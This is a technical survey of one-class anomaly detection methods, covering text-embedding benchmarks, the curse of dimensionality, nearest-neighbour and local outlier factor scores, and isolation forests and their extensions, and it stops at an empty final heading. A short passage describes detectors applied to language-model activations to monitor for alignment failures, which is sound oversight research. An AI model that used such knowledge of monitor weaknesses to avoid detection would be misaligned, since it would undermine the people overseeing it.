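In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) ran the same ten detectors on 33 kinds of text embedding, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Their 12 data sets include ordinary text messages with spam as the anomalies, and encyclopaedia articles on one topic with articles on other topics as the anomalies. The table shows the AUC of the nearest-neighbour detector.

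| Embedding | Average over 12 data sets | Spam messages |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, an older method that averages word vectors | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| BERT, a language model from 2018 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Average over all 33 embeddings | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Best embedding for each data set | 0.91 | 0.95 |

With the older embeddings, the detector ranked spam as more normal than real messages. The last row overstates what a user could achieve, because choosing the best embedding requires labelled anomalies, and no embedding was best on every data set. With the best embeddings, neural detectors had no advantage over nearest neighbours or a one-class support vector machine.

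Even modern embeddings can give little weight to the difference a user cares about. In a smaller comparison, the members were favourable film reviews and the anomalies were unfavourable ones. Nearest neighbours on embeddings from Mistral-7B, a language model, had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.54 on two collections. When Xiao and Fan showed a version of the same model 100 favourable reviews and asked it to rate how abnormal each new one was, it reached 0.73 and 0.82. Their prompt told the model to look for changes in meaning and intent, among other things, whereas embedding distances are computed without such instructions. On encyclopaedia topics, nearest neighbours did better, with AUCs of at least 0.85, compared with at most 0.57 for asking the model directly.

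Researchers also apply these detectors to a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads, to detect when the model is in an unfamiliar situation or behaving unusually. The results depend heavily on which activations they use. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector worked best on the last token's activations in a model trained to classify texts as safe or unsafe. That training had concentrated the relevant information at the last token.

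*AP-OOD* (2026) uses a learned rule, rather than a fixed one, to combine the activations of a text's tokens. Its average AUC for a small model and five kinds of unfamiliar text was 0.87, compared with 0.68 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.65 for nearest neighbours. On 4chan posts, its AUC was 0.88, compared with only 0.35 for the Mahalanobis distance. The method also changes the score, so the features may not account for the whole gain.

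*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison because it applies the Mahalanobis distance to several kinds of features from the same models. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, this detector reached an AUC of 0.73 with a Mistral model's activations at the best layer, and 0.91 with attributions, which estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the answer. For a model from Meta, the AUC stayed between 0.48 and 0.58 with every kind of feature. Someone with only normal examples could not have known beforehand that attributions would work well for one model and fail for the other.

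## High dimension and its effect on kernel density and nearest-neighbour detectors

Each measurement adds a dimension to the space in which a detector works. Researchers blame many failures on the "curse of dimensionality", a phrase the mathematician Richard Bellman used in 1961. The phrase covers three difficulties: examples become too sparse for estimating the density, distances between items become nearly equal, and irrelevant features obscure relevant ones. These difficulties make it very hard to draw a tight boundary in high dimensions, but a detector can often still rank strange items above ordinary ones.

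### Too few examples for the space

The best bandwidth for a kernel density estimate balances the blur from smoothing against random error. For a density whose slope changes gradually, the mean squared error then shrinks like

$$n^{-4/(4+d)}$$

According to *Density Estimation*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, no estimator converges faster for all densities of this smoothness. The rate has the same exponent as Rigollet and Vert's bound on excess mass.

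A rate doesn't say how many examples one needs to begin with. A well-known table by Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, answers this for an easy case, which is estimating a standard Gaussian density at its centre. With a Gaussian kernel, the mean squared error, divided by the square of the true density, is exactly

$$\Big[1-(1+h^2)^{-d/2}\Big]^2+\frac1n\Big[h^{-d}(2+h^2)^{-d/2}-(1+h^2)^{-d}\Big]$$

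The first term comes from the blur and the second from chance. The table below gives the smallest n for which the best bandwidth reduces the total to 0.1, a typical error of about 32%. The last row extends Silverman's table using the same formula.

| Measurements per item | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 8 | 43,700 |
| 10 | 842,000 |
| 20 | About 19 trillion |

Calculations that use only the rate can greatly underestimate the number of examples needed. *The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online course notes, ignores the constants in the error bound and finds that eight measurements need 63,096 examples to match the accuracy of 100 examples with one measurement. If we start from four examples with one measurement, the same method gives only 28 examples for eight measurements, compared with 43,700 in the table.

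The density is also easiest to estimate at the centre, but a detector depends on the estimate at the boundary. With ten measurements, the density at the boundary of the smallest region with 95% coverage is about 1/9,500 of its peak. At the same bandwidth, it takes thousands of times as many examples to make the relative error from chance as small there as at the centre. Silverman points out that a kernel estimate with a single bandwidth tends to show spurious bumps in the tails, and that smoothing them away hides detail in the main part of the distribution.

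These figures depend on the measure of error. Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, found that the required sample sizes are substantially smaller for the average absolute error than for the squared error. But simulations suggest that difficulties still begin at a low dimension. Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard (2021), in *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation*, found that even with 100,000 examples their method struggled with more than five dimensions unless some of the measurements were irrelevant. They knew of no classical kernel method that avoids this problem.

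Sparse data can leave even the middle of the space empty. Suppose 20 measurements are independent and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that an item has all 20 between ¼ and ¾ is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so 1,000 examples will almost certainly include no such item. *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) shows that the same happens for any density with a fixed upper limit once the number of measurements slightly exceeds the logarithm of the number of examples. Two distributions that differ only in this central region then look the same. The examples therefore don't show whether items that are moderate in every respect belong to the concept.

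### Distances that become nearly equal

Imagine describing screwdrivers by d yes-or-no features, each of which is a fair coin flip. Any two screwdrivers then differ in about half of the features. With 1,000 examples, we can calculate how many features typically separate a new screwdriver from its nearest and farthest examples:

| Features | Differences from the nearest example | Differences from the farthest example | Ratio |
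|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | – |
| 100 | 34 | 66 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 449 | 551 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 4,840 | 5,160 | 1.07 |

The differences have an average of d/2 and a standard deviation of √d/2, so their relative spread shrinks like 1/√d. In a 1999 paper, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general version of this. They take a fixed number of independent examples and a new item chosen independently of them. Let D be the distance from the new item to an example. If, for some positive power p,

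$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D^p)}{(\mathbb E[D^p])^2}\to 0\quad\text{as } d\to\infty$$

then for every ε above zero, the probability that the farthest example is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest approaches 1. The proof is short. The condition forces each Dᵖ, divided by its average, towards 1, and since the number of examples is fixed, the smallest and largest of these values also approach 1. In the coin-flip example, the left side is 1/d if D counts the differences and p is 1.

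The features needn't be independent or have the same spread. Beyer and colleagues show that the condition still holds in a case where every feature is correlated with every other and each new one varies more than the last. In their simulation with a million examples, the farthest example was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. The correlated features gave almost the same result as independent ones.

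However, the theorem only describes a limit, and convergence can be slow. In another of their examples, the features are independent Gaussians with variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The theorem's condition holds, but with 10,000 features the standard deviation of the squared distances is still about 19% of their mean.

The condition fails if all the items lie on a line, however many features describe them. It can also fail if the items form tight clusters and each new item falls inside one, because the other members of its cluster are much closer to it than everything else. Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger argued for similar reasons in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases* that pessimism about nearest neighbours rested on over-restrictive assumptions.

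### Why detection can improve as distances even out

The theorem is about the distances from a single item to different examples. Even when those distances are almost equal for each item, some items can still be clearly farther from the examples than others, and a detector uses this difference between items.

Suppose each of d details is correct in 90% of genuine screwdrivers and in 80% of fakes, independently of the others. An item's score is its average number of differences from a large set of genuine examples. A correct detail adds 0.1 to the score and a wrong one adds 0.9, so an item with m wrong details scores 0.1d + 0.8m. With 100 details, genuine screwdrivers score about 18 on average and fakes about 26. The gap between the two mean scores grows in proportion to d, but the chance variation in scores grows only in proportion to √d. The AUC therefore rises from about 0.73 with ten details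 to 0.98 with 100 and practically 1 with 1,000, even though Beyer and colleagues' condition holds and the distances from each item become more and more equal.

This works because every detail is relevant. Irrelevant details, which are correct in 90% of genuine screwdrivers and also in 90% of fakes, add chance variation without widening the gap between the two. If 100 relevant details are mixed with 1,000 irrelevant ones, the AUC falls from 0.98 to about 0.76, and with 10,000 irrelevant ones it falls to about 0.59. More generally, the detector does well if the number of relevant features is large compared with the square root of the total. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen's theorem covers the extreme case in which anomalies differ in only one feature, so this condition is not met.

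*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) overlooks this distinction. It correctly notes that distances can become nearly equal unless the number of examples grows exponentially with dimension. But it concludes that nearest-neighbour methods, kernel density estimators and everything else that relies on local geometry effectively break down in high dimensions. This conclusion is too strong, because the fake screwdrivers become easier to detect as the number of relevant details grows. A nearest-neighbour detector also reached an AUC of 0.97 on photographs using features from DINO, which had hundreds of dimensions.

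### Scores based on neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour score of an item is either its distance to the kth nearest example or its average distance to the k nearest. With the six screwdrivers of 10, 11, 12, 13, 20 and 21 cm as examples and k = 2, a new screwdriver of 11.5 cm scores 0.5 by either rule, and one of 16 cm scores 4 by the first rule and 3.5 by the second.

A detector that accepts every item whose kth nearest example is within a distance r accepts the points that lie in at least k of the balls of radius r drawn around the examples. With k = 1, this is Devroye and Wise's estimator. With k = 2 and r = 1 cm, the accepted region is 10 to 13 cm and 20 to 21 cm. Adding a mislabelled 16 cm pencil to the examples would not change the accepted region, because no other example's ball overlaps the pencil's.

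The kth-neighbour distance also gives a density estimate. If the ball that just reaches the kth nearest example has volume V, the estimated density is k/(nV). Since V grows with the radius, ranking items by this distance ranks them by estimated density.

A distance of 1 cm can mean different things in different places, though. Suppose a factory makes short screwdrivers of 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 cm and long ones of 20, 22, 24 and 26 cm. A new 11.3 cm screwdriver is 1 cm from its nearest example, and so is one of 23 cm, but only the first seems out of place. The local outlier factor, which Breunig, Kriegel and two colleagues proposed in 2000, compares each item's surroundings with those of its neighbours. Let D_k(o) be the distance from example o to its own kth nearest neighbour, and let N_k(x) be the k examples nearest to x. The local density of x is

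$$\ell(x)=\left[\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\max\big(D_k(o),\,\|x-o\|\big)\right]^{-1}$$

and its local outlier factor is

$$\mathrm{LOF}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\ell(o)}{\ell(x)}$$

Taking the maximum prevents an item that lies very close to one example from getting an enormous local density. A factor near 1 means the item is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a high factor means it is more isolated than they are. With k = 2, the 11.3 cm screwdriver has a factor of 7.0 and the 23 cm one has a factor of 0.67.

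The local outlier factor accepts points in low-density places if the examples around them are equally sparse. A user may want this, but the accepted region doesn't approximate a minimum-volume set, because it includes wide margins around sparse groups, where covering each additional member requires the most volume.

### When nearest neighbours separate members from anomalies

In *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019) worked out conditions under which neighbour distances separate members from anomalies. In their model, a share ε of the training data is contamination, and every anomaly is at least a distance η from every possible member. They assume that, under the members' distribution, a ball of radius r around any member x has probability at least a·rᵇ, capped at 1. Here b acts as the dimension of the members' distribution,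 while a depends on x and is smaller where members are sparse, for example near the edge of the distribution.

The argument is simplest for the kth-neighbour distance. Let m = k/n be the share of the data that the ball around an item has to contain, and suppose that m is greater than ε. Around an anomaly, a ball of radius less than η contains only other anomalies. They make up at most ε of the data, so the ball must have a radius of at least η. Around a member, a ball of radius r contains at least (1 − ε)a·rᵇ of the data. The member therefore scores lower than every anomaly if

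$$\left(\frac{m}{(1-\varepsilon)\,a}\right)^{1/b}<\eta$$

Members in dense regions meet this condition most easily, so any mistakes involve members near the edge. With a threshold just below η, the detector wrongly rejects some members but accepts no anomalies, as long as the gap exists and there is enough data.

The condition that m is greater than ε is essential. If five of the supposed screwdrivers are identical pencils and k is 2, each pencil has its two nearest neighbours at distance zero, so it looks like the most normal item. The local outlier factor can also fail when anomalies form a cluster, and Gu and colleagues give an example in which it mistakes some anomalies for members.

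Dimension affects how large the gap must be. Suppose members are spread evenly over a cube with sides of 10 units, k is 2% of the number of examples, and the contamination is 1%. In two dimensions, a member well inside the square is safe if anomalies are more than about 0.8 units away. The gap has to be more than 6 units in ten dimensions and about 10 units, the length of the cube's side, in 20 dimensions. Reducing k hardly helps. Even if k is 0.1% of the examples and there is no contamination, the gap in 20 dimensions must be at least 8.5 units. Small differences in many relevant features can add up to such a gap, but a difference in only one feature has to be as large as the gap itself.

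Gu and colleagues also bound the error from having a finite sample. With 100 measurements, a million examples and k equal to 2% of the examples, their proof guarantees with 95% confidence that, for every possible item, the ball reaching its kth neighbour contains between about 0.3% and 3.7% of the true distribution. For the training examples alone, the range is about 1.8% to 2.2%, regardless of the number of measurements. The wider range covers even items that a system has deliberately searched for. But it concerns only how accurately the program measures the score, and an accurate score can still be a poor guide to membership.

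The detectors were also tested on four data sets with labelled anomalies. On the two with 617 measurements per item, the average distance to k neighbours had AUCs of 0.68 and 0.72, and the local outlier factor had 0.73 and 0.78. On the two with about 30 measurements per item, the average distance did better, with 0.98 on both, while the local outlier factor had 0.81 and 0.95. The results suggest that comparing an item with its neighbourhood, as the local outlier factor does, may help in high dimensions, but four data sets are too few to separate the effect of dimension from that of other differences between them.

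### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The nominal dimension of the data, the number of measurements per item, can be much higher than the number of ways the items vary. As *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes, the extra measurements may be noise, or the items may lie near a curve or surface. The dimension of that curve or surface is the intrinsic dimension of the data. For example, if an object can only rotate, photographs of it lie on a curve, however many pixels they have.

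Neighbour distances adapt to the intrinsic dimension of the data, even when that dimension is unknown. In Gu and colleagues' condition, b is the intrinsic dimension, so if the members fill a flat square sheet inside a 20-dimensional space, the required gap is again 0.8 units instead of 10. The relative error from chance in a kernel estimate also depends on b, because on a b-dimensional surface a ball with radius equal to the bandwidth h contains about nhᵇ examples, up to a constant, instead of nhᵈ. Ordinary density is infinite on such a surface, but the smoothed estimate is finite and can rank items.

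Beyer and colleagues confirmed the effect on distances in a simulation. When they generated data from only two underlying variables, the contrast between near and far examples stayed about the same as in one or two dimensions, even with 100 measurements per example. They also tried to estimate the intrinsic dimension of two real data sets but couldn't, because halving the range of every measurement was enough to put most examples in different cells. They concluded that the data were either inherently high-dimensional or lacked the kind of structure that the method can detect.

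Measuring the intrinsic dimension can require too much data. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) calculates that one method needs about 19 neighbours around a point for a dimension of 2, 528 for 20, and 2.6 × 10¹⁴ for 200. These neighbours should all lie within a small region, so the whole data set would have to be even larger. A user may therefore benefit from a low intrinsic dimension without being able to confirm that the data have one.

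A low intrinsic dimension has a drawback for a conservative concept. If the sheet has sides of 10 units and k is 2% of the examples, the threshold on the kth-neighbour distance has to be about 1.1 units to accept 95% of members, including most of those near the edges. The detector then also accepts items up to about 0.7 units off the sheet in any direction, although every member lies on it. If the sheet represents burritos that vary in length and width, recorded in centimetres, and another measurement is botulinum toxin in grams, the detector would accept a burrito with 0.7 grams of toxin, which is thousands of times a lethal dose. The amount of toxin the detector accepts depends on how widely the examples are spaced in length and width, whereas a box around the same examples would allow none.

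### A good ranking with a loose boundary

Chen suggests replacing the density in high dimensions with a surrogate that is easier to estimate, such as the density after smoothing with a fixed bandwidth. *Density Estimation* shows that the largest error in estimating this smoothed density shrinks at least as fast as √(log n/n), whatever the dimension, and argues that finding the regions with most of the probability should count as success. However, the constant in the bound gets worse with dimension, so the bandwidth has to be wide. A wide bandwidth may be good enough for ranking, but it removes the detail that a tight boundary needs.

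Suppose items have 100 independent Gaussian features, 50 with a standard deviation of 1 and 50 with a standard deviation of ½. A detector that scores items by their average squared distance to all the examples, as a very wide Gaussian kernel in effect does, accepts a ball around the average item. The smallest region with the same coverage is an ellipsoid, narrower in the features that vary less. Let anomalies be items shifted by ½ in every feature. At 95% coverage, the two regions compare as follows:

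| | Ball | Smallest region |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Relative volume | About 400,000 | 1 |
| Largest deviation allowed in one of the less variable features | 18 standard deviations | 11 standard deviations |

The AUCs are similar because AUC depends only on items that occur, and each item's score adds up evidence from 100 features. The volumes differ greatly because errors in the boundary multiply across dimensions. Making a region 5% wider in every direction increases its volume by 5% in one dimension, but by a factor of about 130 in 100 dimensions. Calibration on held-out members doesn't help, since both regions already have exactly the right coverage.

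In this example, someone who knew the features were independent Gaussians could estimate the 100 standard deviations from a few hundred examples and get very close to the ellipsoid, because knowing the shape makes up for the missing data. If the shape is unknown, a kernel narrow enough to follow the boundary in 100 dimensions would cover hardly any examples.

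## Isolation forests and the shape of the region they accept

An isolation forest scores items by random cuts instead of densities or distances. Liu, Ting and Zhou proposed this now-standard baseline in 2008 to find anomalies already present in a data set. When trained on positive examples alone, it can accept a region of infinite volume.

### From random cuts to a score

A forest typically has 100 trees. To build each tree, a program does the following:

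1. Draw a small random subsample of the examples, usually 256.
2. Pick a feature at random, and a cut point at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the subsample.
3. Separate the examples below the cut from those above it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each part, until every example is alone or the tree has reached a height limit, which is eight cuts for 256 examples.

To score an item, the program passes it down every tree and counts the cuts on its path, which is its depth in that tree. An unusual item tends to have a small depth, because a few random cuts are enough to separate it. The score is

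$$s(x)=2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac1i-\frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

where h̄(x) is the average depth over all the trees and n is the size of the subsample. The constant c(n) is the average depth of an unsuccessful search in a random binary search tree, a data structure that splits in the same way. For 256 examples it is about 10.2, so an item with an average depth of 5 scores 2^(−5/10.2), or about 0.71. An item with an average depth of 10.2 scores exactly 0.5, and higher scores are stranger. If the height limit stops a path while m examples are still together, the program adds c(m) to the depth to estimate the missing cuts.

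According to Liu, Ting and Zhou, small subsamples make isolation forests fast and reduce two kinds of error, swamping and masking. In swamping, ordinary items look anomalous because they are close to anomalies. In masking, anomalies are so numerous and close together that they look ordinary.

### Boxes without outer walls

Each cut is perpendicular to one feature's axis, so a tree divides the space into boxes. *Functional Isolation Forest* (2019) describes how a tree that isolates all 256 examples makes 255 cuts and ends with 256 boxes that fill the space. Depth is constant within each box. Averaging over trees produces smaller boxes, and the accepted region is a union of these.

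Every cut leaves at least one example on each side, so every box in a tree contains at least one example. The outermost boxes extend to infinity, so in every tree, any object falls in the same box as some example.

Suppose we lengthen the longest screwdriver in the training data without changing anything else about it. Every cut on length lies below the screwdriver's original length, so the longer version follows the same path down every tree and gets the same score. If the forest accepts the original, it also accepts a version a kilometre long.

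The accepted region can therefore be bounded only if the forest rejects every example that has the smallest or largest value of some feature. With 1,000 examples and 50 independent features, there are about 95 such examples. If a user sets the threshold to reject 50 of the 1,000, at least about 45 of these extreme examples remain in the accepted region, and each adds a channel of infinite volume to it.

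Features that never vary are even worse, because their smallest and largest values are equal and leave no room for a cut. If every good burrito contains no botulinum toxin, an isolation forest never splits on the toxin, so it gives a burrito with a gram of it the same score as an otherwise identical clean one.

When an isolation forest is trained only on normal examples, the only examples with small depths are rare but genuine members. The forest tends to reject new members that resemble them, yet an anomaly far more extreme in the same direction scores no higher. Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam point out both problems in *Anomaly Detection Forest* (2020) and conclude that isolation forests are poorly suited to learning from normal examples alone.

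One remedy is to add empty boxes. Once a part contains at most a tenth of the subsample, the program places its remaining cuts outside the range of the examples in that part. An item that falls into an empty box stops at a small depth. This version had a higher AUC than the ordinary forest on 10 of 14 data sets.

It doesn't solve the botulinum problem, though. By default, the new cuts lie at most one standard deviation beyond the values in the subsample. A feature that never varies, such as the toxin, has a standard deviation of zero, so the published rule cannot place a cut on it. A forest for conservative concepts would need a minimum margin for such features, and someone would have to choose it.

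### False normal regions

Isolation forests can also accept empty regions between groups of examples. *Hybrid Isolation Forest* (2017) called these blind spots. In *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018), Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner mapped them by training forests on artificial data with two features and scoring points across the plane.

One data set has two round clusters, centred at (0, 10) and (10, 0). The map shows low anomaly scores at both clusters, as it should, but also at the empty corners near (0, 0) and (10, 10). Suppose the first cut separates the clusters at x = 5. An item at (0, 0) then shares a box with the cluster at (0, 10). Later cuts on x fall close to 0, on both sides of the item, so isolating it takes many of these cuts. If the first cut is at y = 5 instead, the item shares a box with the other cluster, and the same thing happens with cuts on y. An item at (−10, −10)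 is extreme in both features and is much easier to isolate.

The corner at (0, 0) combines two values that are each common but never occur together. A system that uses a conservative concept should be cautious about such combinations, as with the burrito that contains both preservatives.

An isolation forest produces a distorted score map even for a single round cluster, with bands of low anomaly scores along both axes. An item at (4, 0) therefore looks more normal than one at (3, 3), which is about as far from the centre. When the data lie along a wave, the forest scores the whole rectangle around the wave as normal, including the empty spaces between the crests.

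The extended isolation forest replaces these cuts with slanted ones. At each step, the program draws a random direction n, with every direction equally likely, and a random point p within the range of the current examples. An item x goes to one side if

$$(x-p)\cdot n\le 0$$

and to the other side if not. In the new maps, the false clusters and the bands are gone. Hariri and colleagues also tried rotating each subsample by a random angle before building an ordinary tree. This removed the false clusters too, but only because the distortions of differently rotated trees average out.

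To measure the improvement, they trained both kinds of forest on 2,000 points and added 200 anomalies:

| Data | AUC, ordinary cuts | AUC, slanted cuts |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 0.919 | 0.999 |
| Two clusters | 0.869 | 0.999 |
| Wave | 0.809 | 0.924 |

These figures depend on where the anomalies were, which Hariri and colleagues don't specify. All four figures for the wave are also identical to those the paper gives for a real data set about forests, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The maps are better evidence than the table because they cover the empty regions directly.

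Slanted cuts don't close the region. Hariri and colleagues found that the scores still level off far from the data, because moving a distant item farther out doesn't change which side of each cut it falls on. If the threshold accepts items at that level in some direction, the accepted region extends to infinity in that direction. With only one feature, a slanted cut is the same as an ordinary one.

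Slanted cuts do help with features that never vary. A slanted cut usually depends on every feature, so if a burrito contains enough toxin, its other measurements have little effect on which side of the cut it falls, and it tends to get a small depth. How much toxin is enough depends on the units and on how much the other features vary.

Slanted cuts can also miss the examples and leave an empty branch. Lesouple, Baudoin and colleagues, in *Generalized Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection*, treat this as a defect and prevent it, which makes the method faster with similar performance. For a conservative concept, though, some empty branches may be useful, because they can serve the same purpose as the empty boxes that Sternby and colleagues add deliberately.

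Slanted cuts have another drawback in high dimensions. Donhauzer (2026) notes in *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* that a random direction in such spaces is nearly at right angles to every axis. With 100 independent features on the same scale, being five standard deviations out in one feature typically shifts an item by only 0.4 standard deviations along the direction of a given cut. An ordinary forest uses that feature in only about one cut in 100, but in those cuts the item is shifted by the full five.

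Donhauzer's version lets users draw directions more often from the features that matter most, but users have to know which features those are. Donhauzer also warns that giving one feature more weight may hardly change the scores when there are many others.

### The expected depth of an item

In *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out the exact depths an ordinary forest assigns when there is only one feature, assuming that each tree uses all the examples and has no height limit.

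Their proof treats the growth of a tree as a random walk. Suppose we follow the 12 cm screwdriver in a set of six measuring 10, 11, 12, 13, 20 and 21 cm. The walk's position is the pair of shortest and longest lengths still in its box, so it starts at (10, 21). The first cut is equally likely to fall anywhere in these 11 cm. With probability 7/11 it falls between 13 and 20 cm and the walk moves to (10, 13), and with probability 1/11 it falls between 10 and 11 cm and the walk moves to (11, 21). The walk ends at (12, 12), and the number of steps is the screwdriver's depth in the tree.

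Each gap between neighbouring examples can add at most one step. For the gap from 13 to 20 cm to add one, a cut has to fall there while the 12 cm and 20 cm screwdrivers still share a box. The first cut to separate those two is equally likely to fall anywhere between them, so the probability is 7/8. Adding up such probabilities for all the gaps gives the expected depth of example i, with the examples in order of size:

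$$\bar h(x_i)=\sum_{k<i}\frac{x_{k+1}-x_k}{x_i-x_k}+\sum_{k>i}\frac{x_k-x_{k-1}}{x_k-x_i}$$

*RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) gives a shorter proof and a geometric interpretation. Each term is the length of a gap divided by the distance from the item to the gap's far end, which is a kind of apparent size. An item in a crowd has many nearby gaps that look large from its position, while an isolated item has one gap that looks large and others that look tiny.

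Zheng and colleagues also derive the depth of a new item. Beyond the shortest or longest example, it equals that example's depth. Inside a gap, it changes in a straight line from the depth of one neighbour to that of the other, because the cut that separates the neighbours is equally likely to fall anywhere between them. For the six screwdrivers, this gives:

| Length | Expected depth |
|---|---|
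| 10 cm or less | 2.62 |
| 11 cm | 3.38 |
| 12 cm | 3.49 |
| 13 cm | 2.96 |
| 16 cm | 2.69 |
| 20 cm | 2.34 |
| 21 cm or more | 2.18 |

The forest ranks a 16 cm screwdriver, in the middle of the gap in the examples, as more normal than three of the six examples. A threshold that accepts all six examples accepts every possible length. To exclude very short and very long screwdrivers, the forest must also reject the examples of 10, 20 and 21 cm. It then accepts every length from just over 10 cm to 16.8 cm, and more than half of that range is in the gap.

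This is partly because there are so few examples. Suppose a factory makes two groups of 500 rods, with lengths 1 mm apart within each group and a gap of 50 mm between the groups. By the same formula, rejecting 18 of the 1,000 rods is enough to exclude the gap and everything beyond the longest and shortest rods, so the forest's region is quite tight. The method can therefore work well with one feature and plenty of data, even though it doesn't measure length or density directly.

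### Which anomalies stand out

Zheng and colleagues used the formula to compare isolation forests with nearest neighbours when the data already contain anomalies. They asked how large the gap between the anomalies and ordinary items must be before the method ranks the anomalies as strangest. We can calculate this for 1,000 ordinary rods whose lengths are 1 mm apart. In the second row, the ordinary rods form two groups of 500, with the odd rod halfway between them. In the third row, the odd rods are also 1 mm apart. The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the k nearest rods.

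| Odd rods | Isolation forest | 5 nearest neighbours | 20 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One beyond the end | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| One between two groups | 33 mm | 2.2 mm | 6 mm |
| Ten together beyond the end | 112 mm | Never | 10 mm |

An isolation forest detects a single odd rod at the end as easily as nearest neighbours do, but it is much less sensitive to one in the middle. This is because cuts on both sides add to a central item's depth, while an item at the end has cuts on only one side. The gap needed to detect a central anomaly grows with the square root of the number of ordinary items, and the gap needed to detect a cluster of anomalies grows with the square of the cluster's size.

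The nearest-neighbour method needs smaller gaps here, but only if k is large enough. With k = 5, the rods in the cluster have enough close neighbours to look normal however far the cluster is from the other rods. Zheng and colleagues conclude that isolation forests are more cautious but depend less on a well-chosen setting. Subsampling also helps the forest with clusters, because a subsample of 256 would include only two or three of the ten odd rods on average.

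Szalai and Horváth found a similar pattern in experiments with two features. When the anomalies formed one tight cluster, the isolation forest had an AUC of 0.956. Nearest neighbours had an AUC of 0.002, which means it ranked almost every anomaly as more normal than the ordinary items. On data with one dense and one sparse group, and anomalies in a ring around the dense one, the isolation forest had an AUC of 0.961 and nearest neighbours 0.846. The local outlier factor had a perfect AUC on the second data set but only 0.365 on the first.

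Isolation forests are also weak at detecting an unexpected excess of items in a region that is already dense. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) explains that depth depends mainly on where the data lie and how sparse they are. Extra items in a dense region make it denser, so they look more normal.

### Stable scores without a limit on volume

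As trees are added, the average depth converges to its expected value. Zheng and colleagues prove that with M trees, each built from n examples,

$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{average depth}-\text{expected depth}|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2M/n^2}$$

For trees with 256 examples, this inequality requires about 121,000 trees to be 95% sure of an error below one cut, because it allows for depths of up to 256. The usual height limit keeps the recorded depth between 1 and about 18, which reduces the requirement to about 550 trees. In practice fewer may be enough. On a collection of handwritten digits, *Isolation forests* (2021) measured an average standard error of about 1.5% of the depth with 100 trees, though it recommends 200 because the AUC often kept improving.

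This guarantee concerns only the randomness of the trees. With infinitely many trees, the score no longer depends on random cuts, but the forest still accepts the empty corners between two clusters and gives the same score to every screwdriver longer than the longest example.

Conformal calibration can also limit an isolation forest's false rejection rate, as it can for any detector. But no theorem limits the volume of the accepted region at a given coverage, and a general one is impossible for the standard algorithm because that volume can be infinite. For example, if members are spread evenly over a cube with 50 features and the forest rejects 50 of its 1,000 training examples, the accepted region usually has infinite volume, even though the cube contains every member and has finite volume. A useful theorem would have to bound the volume of a region restricted in advance, for example by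 rejecting everything outside the range of the training examples.

No general formula is known even for the expected depth when there are two or more features. Calculating it for each feature separately and taking the average can give the wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues show this with four points, (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5). The true expected depth of the first is 491/288, while the average over the two features is 492/288. With five points in the plane, the answer takes at least six different forms, depending on how the points are arranged. Zheng and colleagues suggest looking for upper and lower bounds instead.

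In October 2026, Szalai and Horváth wrote that the exact depth for several features was still unknown. Their method, RIFT, extends the one-feature formula directly, without random cuts. It connects the examples with the shortest network of straight links, called a minimum spanning tree, and adds up how large each link appears from an item's position. The result for each example is exactly the expected depth in an isolation forest when there is only one feature. With two features, the maps are smooth and have no bands along the axes. On real data, RIFT's average AUC was almost the same as the isolation forest's.

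For large data sets and new items, the method uses an ensemble of small networks and connects each item to its nearest example. As an item moves away from the data, the links between examples become tiny relative to its distance, so its total falls towards 1. Any threshold above 1 therefore gives a bounded region. With all six screwdrivers in one network, a length of 100 cm gets 1.13, well below the lowest value for an example, 2.18.

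The gap is still a problem. A 16 cm screwdriver scores 3.57, higher than any of the six examples. The program connects it to the 13 cm example but still counts the whole 7 cm link from 13 to 20 cm, which is very large relative to the 4 cm between 16 cm and the far end of the link. In this small example, the new method closes the outside of the region but rates the empty middle as most normal.

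## Experiments that measure how tight the accepted region is

The theorems limit a region's volume in the long run or relative to a fixed list of candidates, and there is no general limit for isolation forests. But anyone with a trained detector can estimate the volume of its accepted region without real negatives, by scattering artificial points evenly over the space and counting how many the detector accepts.

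For example, the kernel density estimate for the six screwdrivers, with a bandwidth of 1 cm and a threshold of 0.05, accepted two intervals with a total length of 8 cm. If we draw 1,000 artificial lengths uniformly at random between 0 and 40 cm, about 200 of them fall in the accepted region, so the estimated length is 0.2 × 40 = 8 cm. The count typically varies by about 13, so the estimate is usually within about half a centimetre of the true length.

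### Tuning a detector with artificial outliers

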